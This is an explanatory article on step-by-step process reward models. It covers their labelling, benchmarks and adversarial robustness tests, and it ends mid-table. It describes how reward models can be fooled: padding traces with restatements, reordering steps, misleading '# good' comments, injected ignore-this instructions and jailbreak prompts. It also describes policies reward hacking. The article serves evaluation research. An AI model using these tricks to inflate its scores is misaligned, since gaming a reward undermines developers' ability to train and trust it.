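# Testing the robustness of step-by-step reward models against adversarial inputs

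## What step-by-step reward models are and how they are used

A reward model is a model trained to score text, with higher scores meant to indicate better text. Developers of large language models use these scores where human judgment would be too slow or expensive, for instance to compare thousands of candidate answers or to steer training. On multi-step reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming, a language model usually writes out its working before answering. This written solution, divided into steps, is called a trace, and the model that writes it is called the policy.

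An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole trace. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the outcome score as r = R(p, τ) and the score of step i as r_i = R(p, τ_1, …, τ_i), where p is the problem, τ is the trace, and τ_1 to τ_i are its first i steps.

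Suppose the policy is asked how many rolls a baker has left after making 24, selling a third of them in the morning and selling half of the remainder in the afternoon. The right answer is 8. The policy might write the following trace, shown with illustrative scores.

| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A third of 24 is 8, so the baker sells 8 rolls in the morning. | 0.97 |
| 2 | 24 − 8 = 18, so 18 rolls remain. | 0.08 |
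| 3 | Half of 18 is 9, so 9 rolls are left. | 0.05 |

An outcome reward model would return a single low score for the whole solution, say 0.04, which wouldn't show where the error is. The PRM's scores drop at step 2, where the subtraction should give 16. Step 3 is harder to judge because it halves 18 correctly, but 18 is the wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats the correctness of a step after an error as ill-defined. It labels prefixes instead, where a prefix is the question plus the steps so far. Under its definition, a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues.

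If the policy makes a second error and writes "half of 18 is 8" in the last step, the two errors cancel and the final answer is right. Checking against an answer key would pass this trace, but a good PRM should still give step 2 a low score.

To build a PRM, developers usually take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and read that number at the end of each step as the step's score. Other PRMs generate a critique of the step first and take the score from the critique, which makes them slower to run.

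### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from traces whose steps already have labels. The most direct way to get these is to pay people to label the steps. Lightman and colleagues did this for PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to competition mathematics problems, but the cost has pushed most later developers towards automatic labels.

Math-Shepherd, a dataset and PRM by Wang and colleagues, uses sampling instead of annotators to label steps. A language model completes a prefix several times, and the procedure counts how many completions reach the known correct answer. Each completion is called a rollout, and the method is called Monte Carlo estimation. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn the count into a label. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and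 0 otherwise.

A developer can also ask a strong general language model, called a model judge, to read the trace and mark each step.

Labelling every step by rollouts takes a lot of computation, so some methods look only for the first wrong step. They label the steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how one such method, OmegaPRM, finds the first wrong step by binary search. OmegaPRM tests a prefix that ends near the middle of the trace, discards the half that cannot contain the first error, and repeats. A trace of 16 steps needs about four tests.

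In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the sources of labels directly by training PRMs on each kind of data and testing them in two ways. In the Best-of-8 test, a policy writes eight solutions to each problem and the PRM picks one. The score is how often the chosen solution has the right final answer. In ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a trace, if there is one. The F1 score balances accuracy on traces with errors and accuracy on traces without them.

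| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, newly built data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new traces | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, even though its dataset was the smallest. It had no such advantage at picking answers, where a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did best. The differences in Best-of-8 scores were small, and none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. This is partly because Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a PRM gets full credit for choosing a trace like the baker's, in which two errors cancel out. Zhang and colleagues checked traces with correct answers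 by hand and found process errors in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems.

### What a step score can mean

Monte Carlo labels also differ from human labels in that they measure how often a particular policy reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts future success this way is called a value model, and Zhang and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo training in effect turns a PRM into one.

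The baker's second step shows how a Monte Carlo label can disagree with a step's correctness. The step is wrong, but suppose three of eight rollouts correct the error and finish with 8. The soft label is then 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1, so the false subtraction enters the training data as a correct step. If a policy recovers from a given error one time in ten, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A correct step can also be labeled 0. If it leaves so much work that the policy succeeds only one time in five, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in Monte Carlo labels mainly to this dependence on a fallible completing model.

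Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed, but performance on both tests fell as they raised the threshold. They had more success filtering the data to keep only traces where the rollouts and a model judge agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting PRM was clearly better at finding errors than the unfiltered Monte Carlo version.

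A third kind of score measures progress, or how much a step changes the chance of success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a design by Setlur and colleagues that adds a term for this change to the ordinary rollout score. If the baker trace has a 90% chance of success after step 1 and a 37.5% chance after step 2, step 2's progress is −0.525.

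Anyone who tests a PRM needs to know which of these quantities it estimates, because the same high score could be right for one PRM and wrong for another. For example, if an added step merely repeats the question, a correctness score should be high because the step is correct. A value score should barely change, since the chance of success stays roughly the same, and a progress score should be close to zero because the step achieves nothing.

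### Choosing, searching and training

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished answers, which is called Best-of-N selection. The policy generates N solutions, the PRM scores the steps of each, and a rule combines the step scores into one number per solution. The solution with the highest number is selected. Liu and colleagues report the best-known result in favour of this method, which comes from Lightman and colleagues. With 1,860 samples per problem from a GPT-4 policy, selection by PRM reached 78.2% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 72.4% for selection by outcome reward model.

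PRMs can also guide search while a solution is being generated. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores the resulting partial traces, and the search extends the best few and drops the rest. This requires a reward model that can score unfinished solutions. In one comparison tabulated by Liu and colleagues, beam search with a PRM reached about 55% on MATH with a 9-billion-parameter policy, against about 45% for Best-of-N with an outcome model. The two setups differ in both search method and reward model, so the ten-point gain can't be attributed to the PRM alone.

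The third use is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates traces and training updates its weights to increase the rewards those traces receive. The usual objective is the expected sum of rewards over the trace, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. An outcome reward model gives a nonzero reward only at the end of the trace, while a PRM gives a dense reward, meaning a training signal at every step.

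Dense rewards are meant to help with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a trace deserve credit or blame for its result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Under an outcome reward, every word of an answer receives the same credit. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) points out that when all answers in a group get the same reward, often zero on hard questions, the comparison provides no training signal and learning stalls. A PRM could still distinguish a trace that failed at step 9 from one that failed at step 2.

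### Where training uses PRMs and where it does without

Despite this argument, much of the reinforcement learning of 2025 and 2026 uses no learned reward model. Where a problem has an answer key or unit tests, a program can check the result and return pass or fail. Hübotter and colleagues say most current approaches use such verifiable rewards. Liu and colleagues, whose survey now includes work from 2026, say it is debated whether reinforcement learning needs PRMs. Some studies find a gain from process rewards, while DeepSeek-R1 and other work suggest that outcome rewards can be enough. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that a process signal can often be derived from outcomes and so adds little new information. They leave open whether the weak results of PRMs in training reflect a basic limit or poor implementation.

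Many research methods for mathematics, code, database queries and software agents use PRMs. Several of these methods limit the PRM's influence. Posterior-GRPO, for code generation, adds the process reward only when the program is correct. PAPO uses process scores only to compare the reasoning of answers that are already right. PROF uses agreement between process and outcome signals to decide which samples to train on. In the first two designs, an inflated step score cannot raise the reward for a wrong answer, provided the outcome check is sound, though it can still favour a worse correct answer over a better one. These papers do not establish what the large laboratories run in production.

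*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) states that seven recent systems (SDPO, G-OPD, REOPOLD, Nemotron-Cascade 2, OpenClaw-RL, RLSD and SRPO) rely on evaluators that assign credit to intermediate reasoning steps. It presents PRMs as one class of such evaluators, and a reader could easily take the list as evidence that PRMs are now standard in training.

The robustness of process reward models (PRMs) matters for the systems that use them, but this list is not good evidence of how many do. SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, works without an "explicit reward model", according to their abstract. It shows the policy some feedback on its own attempt, such as an error message or a successful answer to the same question, and recomputes the probability of each word in the attempt. Words count in the attempt's favour if they have become more probable and against it if they have become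 less probable. This technique, called self-distillation, gives a dense signal, but the signal comes from the policy itself. SRPO, the method of *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), sends correct attempts to GRPO and incorrect ones, where feedback is available, to the same kind of self-teacher. Its basic design has no learned PRM either. Four of the remaining five systems have "distillation" in the titles of their papers, which suggests, but does not prove, that they don't use a learned PRM.

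### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

Every use described above selects for high scores, and when the score is imperfect, this also selects for errors that raise it. A candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, so the highest-scoring candidate tends to be good but also to have an error in its favour. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, then on average half of the winner's lead in score over the typical candidate is error. Selection still helps in this mild case because the other half is a real difference in quality.

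The problem is worse when some wrong answers score higher than any right one. If one sample in a hundred is such an answer, best-of-8 will pick one about 8% of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077. With 500 samples, the figure is above 99%. The reward model is the same in both cases, but selecting from more samples makes it more likely that one of its mistakes determines the chosen answer.

Overoptimisation occurs when pushing a reward model's score past some point makes the true result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

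Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without doing better at the task the reward stands for. It can happen without any change to the policy's weights. Liu and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which a fixed model repeatedly revised its output in response to an evaluator, and the evaluator's score rose while the quality of the output fell.

### Does scoring every step make hacking easier?

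Shihab and colleagues argue that dense supervision enlarges the attack surface, because each intermediate scoring decision is a possible point of failure. A trace of ten steps gives a PRM ten chances to score too high. The policy also determines the number of steps, their boundaries, and often their order. If the training reward is the sum of the step scores, ten steps at 0.9 total 9 points, and adding five checks that verify nothing, scored at 0.8 each, raises the total to 13. Search adds another risk because an inflated score at an early step can cause the procedure to drop the correct branch before its answer is checked.

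The number of scoring decisions is a poor measure of how easy a model is to fool. If the lowest step score decides the result, a wrong trace succeeds only when the PRM gives every bad step a high score, so extra steps only add chances to fail. An outcome reward model usually reads the whole trace, not just the final answer, so an attacker can change the same words for either kind of model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation in models that gave a single score to each response.

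To settle whether PRMs are easier to exploit than learned outcome models, researchers would need to compare two models of the same size, trained on comparable data and attacked with the same effort. Most existing evidence does not come from such a comparison. Liu and colleagues note that several studies find PRMs more prone to reward hacking, but one of those they cite is DeepSeek-R1, whose rewards came from rules that check the answer, so it does not show that PRMs do worse than learned outcome models. Shihab and colleagues tested five PRM-style models and one general language model prompted as a critic, but no learned outcome model.

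## What existing benchmarks test and what they leave out

Researchers usually report a reward model's quality as its score on a benchmark, a set of test items with known labels. RewardBench tests outcome reward models, and ProcessBench and PRMBench test PRMs. The items in all three don't change in response to the tested model's scores, so the results don't show what would happen if someone rewrote a solution to raise its score.

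### Ranking whole answers

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) contains 2,985 items, each with a prompt and two responses, one of them labeled as better. A reward model passes an item if it gives the response labeled better the higher score, and its result is the share of items it passes. The items cover ordinary chat, chat with subtle differences between the responses (Chat Hard), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code).

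*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the mathematics items. The problem is to find the angle at B in a triangle ABC inscribed in a circle, where AB is a diameter and the angle at A is 14°. The better response places the right angle at C and gets 76°, while the worse one places it at B and answers 90°.

According to Wu and colleagues, the best reward models had reached 95% by December 2024, leaving little room to distinguish later models. Part of that success may come from formatting. In every mathematics item, the better response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the worse one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer", so a model could pass these items without checking any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 95% to 73%.

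### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition mathematics (MATH) to two olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). One of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then redivided the solutions into steps of similar size.

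Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution correct. If the first three experts disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions this way, possibly including some of the hardest to judge.

In one item, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. This turns cos 208° into cos 28° and leads to a wrong final answer, when the correct one is 152. The label is 2 because the error is in the third step and steps are counted from zero.

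A PRM judges a flawed solution correctly only if the first step it flags is the one labelled as the error, and it judges a correct solution correctly only if it flags nothing. If a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b is its accuracy on correct ones, its F1 score is 2ab/(a + b). A PRM that never flags anything has a = 0% and b = 100%, so its F1 score is 0.

Many PRMs output a score for each step, so the tester has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, and Jia and colleagues tuned theirs on the MATH part. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used a fixed value of 0.5. Results from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable. Applying a threshold also discards how high a score is. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.51 and 0.99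 both count as "correct".

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 75.8 for its own 14-billion-parameter PRM and 31.5 for Math-Shepherd. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scores 87.9 when prompted to act as a critic, and newer general models may score higher. The 75.8 may not be the highest score for a PRM, because the paper's comparison leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had the best overall result in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. The GPRM model reads the steps after the one it is judging, so a developer who uses it in a step-by-step search must first complete every candidate solution.

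The ProcessBench format has spread beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the same F1 score to nine areas of logical and scientific reasoning.

### Detecting planted errors

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. To create its items, GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include errors of a chosen type. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged the change correct in just over 92% of them, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

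In the paper's opening example, the second step of a solution is redundant and the fifth contradicts the third. Math-Shepherd labels the fifth step as correct. A larger PRM, ReasonEval-34B, flags the fifth step but also wrongly flags the fourth.

Eight of PRMBench's nine categories contain planted errors, and the ninth contains several correct solutions to the same problem. The table gives scores for a PRM from early 2025, for the 14-billion-parameter GPRM, and for people.

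| Category | What the solution contains | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | GPRM-14B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Redundancy | Unnecessary steps | 49.0 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Non-Circular Logic | Reasoning that loops back | 55.1 | 64.8 | 81.7 |
| Empirical Soundness | False statements | 71.8 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
| Step Consistency | Steps that contradict each other | 67.3 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Domain Consistency | Rules that don't apply here | 66.3 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
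| Confidence Invariance | False statements made confidently | 78.5 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisite Sensitivity | Missing conditions | 57.6 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Deception Resistance | Subtly altered statements | 69.1 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Multi-Solution Consistency | No errors | 99.7 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| Overall | | 65.5 | 74.6 | 83.8 |

These figures are PRMScores, which combine an F1 score for detecting wrong steps with one for recognising correct steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the PRMScore as the simple average of the two. Both F1 scores are the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, unlike the F1 in ProcessBench.

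A PRMScore near 50 can mean that a PRM detects almost no errors. In the Non-Redundancy category, the average solution has 15.3 steps, and 2.0 of them are redundant. A model that marked every step as correct would get an F1 of 0 on the redundant steps and 93 on the others, for an average of about 46. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.0, only slightly higher.

Some PRMs mark nearly every step as correct. Song and colleagues found that RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B correctly classified 95% of the correct steps but only 13% of the wrong ones.

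Song and colleagues also compared PRMScores with Best-of-8 accuracy for seven PRMs. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (average rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, yet it had higher Best-of-8 accuracy than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. But the Best-of-8 accuracies all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, so chance could easily have reordered them. The result is better evidence that Best-of-8 fails to separate these PRMs than that detecting errors is useless for choosing answers.

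### Rewording whole answers

Researchers had already stress-tested outcome reward models by editing their inputs. reWordBench applies 28 transformations to RewardBench items. Some, such as paraphrasing, should preserve the meaning. Others, such as adding typos to both responses, may make both worse but should not change which one ranks higher. Wu and colleagues used it to measure how far ranking accuracy fell for ten leading reward models.

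The table covers all 28 transformations for two of these models, with gains shown as negative numbers. Skywork-Reward-27B scores each response separately, while Skywork-Critic-70B compares two responses and selects the better one.

| Transformation (number of variants) | Loss for Skywork-Reward-27B (points) | Loss for Skywork-Critic-70B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle or link (4) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
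| Empty phrases such as "and true is true", repeated (1) | 5 | 1 |
| Better response pasted next to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it (2) | 15 | 11 to 14 |
| Prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher (2) | 19 to 21 | 9 to 15 |
| Paraphrase, translation to Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back (3) | 12 to 15 | 9 to 13 |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets (1) | 20 | 32 |
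| Typos (5) | 11 to 19 | 2 to 4 |
| One word deleted (1) | 4 | 1 |
| Python code compressed (1) | 18 | 2 |
| Comment "# bad" on every line of both programs (1) | 20 | 0 |
| Comment "# bad" on the right program, "# good" on the wrong one (1) | 41 | 57 |
| The other program's code added after the final return statement, where it never runs (1) | 31 | 49 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics (1) | 19 | 15 |
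| Jailbreak prompts, written to make a chatbot drop its safety rules (4) | 7 to 14 | −6 to 3 |

Several models fell far below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. The misleading "good" and "bad" comments reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 96% to 10%, and one jailbreak prompt reduced another model's from 91% to 8%. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so RewardBench rankings are a poor guide to which model will be most robust.

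A determined attacker could probably cause larger losses than these. Wu and colleagues designed the edits by hand, without targeting any particular model, and they expect learned, targeted edits to do more damage. But not every loss is a clear failure, because translation and speech conversion can change the meaning of a sentence, and a human reader might also struggle with a prompt in cipher.

### Training on paraphrases

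Wu and colleagues then tried to make an outcome reward model more robust. They paraphrased each response y in a training set to get y′, and trained the model to minimise

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

where x is the prompt, s is the human-derived score and R is the model's score. The first term is ordinary training. The second penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and α, which they set to 10, controls the size of the penalty.

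| RewardBench subset | Ordinary training: original → edited (%) | Paraphrase training: original → edited (%) | Loss, ordinary → paraphrase training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy caused by the edits shrank by roughly half on Chat Hard, but this overstates the benefit. More than half of the reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original items, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on the edited items. On the safety items, the new model was less accurate both before and after the edits. Reasoning, the subset closest to a PRM's task, had the smallest proportional improvement.

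The new model still improved on edited items in three of the four subsets, including on edits not used in training. It also chose better responses in Best-of-64 selection, as judged by a language model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, later trained outcome models on pairs that differ in a real quality such as factual accuracy, and on pairs labelled as ties. They report that these models were more robust on reWordBench than their baselines.

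### Where step-level attacks fit in

EST-PRM, the stress test by Shihab and colleagues, applies this kind of editing to PRMs. Their paper includes a table that sorts earlier work by the unit tested, the kind of perturbation, whether the work is specific to PRMs, and whether it includes a dense attack, meaning an edit aimed at a reward that scores every step. The version below adds two rows at the bottom.

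| Work | Unit tested | Perturbation | Specific to PRMs? | Dense attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Steps | Natural errors | Yes | No |
| PRMBench | Steps | Step-level errors | Yes | No |
| RewardBench | Whole answer | Various heuristic or model-written errors | No | No |
| "RLHF Hacking" | Whole answer | Adversarial inputs | No | No |
| EST-PRM | Steps | Added steps, reordered steps, confident wording | Yes | Yes |
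| *Added:* reWordBench | Whole answer | 28 rewordings and format changes | No | No |
| *Added:* PRM-BiasBench | Steps | Eight kinds of edit | Yes | Yes |

In the original version, EST-PRM is the only work with a "yes" in the last column, but *Reward Under Attack*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, had already edited solutions and measured how a PRM's step scores respond. It introduced PRMProbe, a framework for auditing PRMs, and PRM-BiasBench, a version of ProcessBench with eight kinds of edit, some that preserve the meaning and others that corrupt it. According to its abstract, PRMs mostly withstand rephrasing but often miss corrupted logic.

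Omitting reWordBench matters less, since the "RLHF Hacking" row (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) already covers adversarial tests of outcome models in general. But that row lists no benchmark, so a reader wouldn't learn that a systematic one existed, with measured losses and a partial remedy.

The table also understates the overlap with PRMBench, which inserts redundant steps and overconfident false statements. These resemble two of EST-PRM's edits, but the measurements differ. PRMBench labels a redundant step as an error that the PRM should flag. EST-PRM adds such steps to a solution and checks whether the solution's overall score changes, on the grounds that the solution is as correct as before.

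### How a PRM can pass the test and choose the wrong answer

Suppose a PRM with a threshold of 0.5 finds the first error in every test solution with a planted arithmetic error, and flags nothing in the correct solutions. The same PRM then has to choose between a correct answer to the baker problem and the trace with the false subtraction in its second step. All the scores in this example are invented.

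| Trace | Step scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.90, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, with seven added restatements | 0.90, 0.20, 0.60, then 0.99 seven times | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The added steps are true but useless, such as "The baker made 24 rolls." Each scores 0.99, and they raise the trace's mean from 0.57 to 0.86, just above the correct trace's mean. If the developer averages step scores, the PRM now selects the wrong answer. If the padded trace were a test item, the PRM would still pass it, because the first step it flags is still the false subtraction.

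Taking the minimum of the step scores would prevent this failure. Jia and colleagues, for example, use thresholded step labels on ProcessBench but the product or minimum of the step scores in Best-of-N selection. But other edits can still manipulate the minimum. If rewording the false subtraction raised its score from 0.20 to 0.85, the third step's 0.60 would become the lowest score, and a similar edit to that step could put the wrong trace ahead.

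PRMBench's redundancy items would expose part of the problem. A PRM that reliably flagged restatements would score them below 0.5, so adding them would lower the wrong trace's mean score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score of 49.0 in that category suggests that it doesn't flag them reliably.

### What a high score implies

A high ProcessBench score means that a PRM, at the chosen threshold, usually finds the first error in solutions like those in the benchmark and rarely flags correct ones. Those solutions came from 2024 open models that were not trying to exploit the PRM under test. A high PRMBench score means something similar for the errors that GPT-4o planted in PRM800K solutions. A high RewardBench score means that a model usually ranks the better of two unedited responses higher.

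None of these results implies that a PRM will give a solution the same score after someone rewords or pads it. The two PRM benchmarks also don't measure how a PRM ranks whole traces after a rule combines their step scores. A low benchmark score is easier to interpret, because a PRM that misses most natural errors will reward wrong solutions even if nobody attacks it.

Even a perfect score does not rule out rare failures. If a PRM caught the error in all 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench, its true miss rate on similar solutions could still be as high as about 1 in 740, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a search through 1,000 wrong solutions would have a 74% chance of finding at least one that the PRM accepts. This assumes that the new solutions resemble those in the benchmark, which is less likely once a policy has trained on the PRM's scores.

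## Deciding what counts as a failure and how scores are read

Two testers can run the same edits on the same PRM and disagree about whether it is robust because one averages the step scores and the other takes the lowest, or because they count different events as failures. Before running an attack, a tester has to decide how to combine the step scores, what counts as a failure, and what the attacker can do.

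### What the attacker can do

*Reward Under Attack* sorts its tests by the access an attacker needs. Edits written in advance need no access to the PRM, attacks that follow gradients need its weights, and training a policy needs only its scores. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) uses the scores to search for edits without training anything, which takes less compute.

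| Access | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| None | Writes edits in advance, such as a rephrasing of every step |
| Score queries | Tries many edits and keeps those that score highest |
| Gradients | Uses the weights to calculate which changes to the input would raise the score |
| Training a policy | Uses the scores as rewards, so that a model learns to write high-scoring traces |

Training a policy requires no more access to the PRM than a search does, but it takes many more queries. The trained policy may be able to exploit the PRM on new problems.

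A test that applies fixed edits can still require querying the PRM. For example, two of EST-PRM's three ways of reordering steps move the step with the highest PRM score to the front or the back, so the tester needs the PRM's scores first.

The right level depends on how the developer will use the PRM. Best-of-N selection is a search by score queries, with a budget of N, even if nobody intends an attack. A PRM used for reinforcement learning needs a test that trains a policy against it. Anyone can run gradient attacks when the weights are public, but the strings these attacks produce in *Reward Under Attack* are not natural text, so a policy is less likely to write them.

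At every level, a failed attack shows only that this attack failed with the number of queries it used, so testers should report that number. Shihab and Afrin, for example, tried 45 edits on each trace.

### Two kinds of failure

A correct solution to the baker problem ends with 8 rolls. Adding the sentence "So far the baker has sold 8 rolls" after the first step is a label-preserving edit. The solution is still correct, so the score should stay the same. Changing the final answer to 9 and adding "Checking this, half of the remaining rolls is 9" is a correctness-flipping edit. It makes the solution wrong, so the score should fall. If the score rises instead, the edit is an exploit.

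In EST-PRM, Shihab and colleagues require every edit to preserve the trace's correctness label (0 or 1), so any change in the score is unjustified. Shihab and Afrin test edits that flip correctness, starting only from correct traces. They count an edit as an exploit if the new final answer is wrong and the trace's score has risen.

An exploit is more serious than a score change under a label-preserving edit, because the PRM scores a specific wrong solution above a specific right one. A score change may do no harm, for instance if the edit raises the score of a correct trace that would have won anyway. It does harm when a wrong trace stays wrong and scores higher. Shihab and Afrin's definition excludes this case because the starting trace is already wrong. EST-PRM includes it, since Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted half of their traces.

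Counting only exploits can also miss a large effect. Suppose a correct trace scores 0.90. Changing its answer to a wrong one lowers the score to 0.30, and padding then raises it to 0.75. The edited trace still scores below the original, so it doesn't count as an exploit. But the padding has added 0.45, and the wrong trace would outrank a correct candidate that scored 0.70. A tester can measure the padding's effect by scoring the trace unedited, with only the wrong answer, and with both changes.

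*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defines failure for single steps. A generator rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and it succeeds if the PRM still classifies the step as correct. With a classification threshold of 0.5, a step whose score falls from 0.98 to 0.60 still counts as a success for the generator. Under Shihab and Afrin's definition, a similar drop in the trace score would not be an exploit.

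*Reward Under Attack* covers both events. By its criteria, the score should stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning and fall sharply when an edit corrupts the reasoning. Some of its corruptions change the question but not the trace, so a sound solution answers the wrong problem. Another removes the question, and it is less clear that the score should fall then, because the PRM has no problem to check the solution against.

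### Five measures of movement

The studies measure movement in five ways. In the table, S is the score of a trace and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Score change | S(edited) − S(original), for one trace |
| Mean inflation | The average score change over a test set |
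| Inflation rate | The share of traces for which S(edited) > (1 + τ) × S(original), with τ = 0.1 in EST-PRM |
| Correlation collapse | ρ between scores and correctness before the edit, minus the same ρ after it |
| Exploit gain | The rise in score if the edit turned a correct trace into a wrong one, and 0 if it did not or if the score fell |

Mean inflation can occur without correlation collapse, and vice versa. In the invented example below, edit A raises every score by 0.1, while edit B swaps the scores of one correct trace and one wrong trace.

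| | Original | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Correct trace 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wrong trace 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wrong trace 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mean inflation | | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Inflation rate | | 100% | 25% |
| Correlation with correctness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

Edit A raises every trace's score but doesn't change the ranking. Edit B doesn't raise the mean score, but it makes the PRM score a wrong trace above a correct one. A tester who reported only mean inflation would focus on Edit A and miss the more serious failure, which Edit B causes.

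The zero correlation collapse for edit A depends on comparing a test set in which no trace has the edit with one in which every trace has it. A policy might use the edit in only some solutions. If only wrong trace 1 gained the extra 0.1, the gap between it and correct trace 2 would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2.

Shihab and colleagues also derive how much correlation an edit destroys when it adds random noise to the scores. If σ_S is the spread of the original scores and σ_η is the spread of the noise, then

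ρ(after) = ρ(before) × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

Adding noise with the same spread as the scores would reduce their correlation with correctness to 71% of its original value. The formula behind this figure assumes that the noise is unrelated to correctness, which may not be true of the paper's own data. The paper presents the effect of step reordering on Math-Shepherd as what the formula predicts, but it also reports that the scores of corrupted traces drift upwards while those of correct traces mostly stay the same, so the shift depends on correctness.

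Interpreting correlation collapse also requires the starting correlation. If a PRM's scores barely track correctness to begin with, the correlation has little room to fall, so the collapse will be small however poorly the PRM handles adversarial inputs. In EST-PRM, the RLHFlow PRM started at only 0.100, compared with 0.434 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

### Where to set the threshold

A relative threshold treats low-scoring and high-scoring traces differently.

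| Original score | Edited score | Rise | Counted at a 10% relative threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
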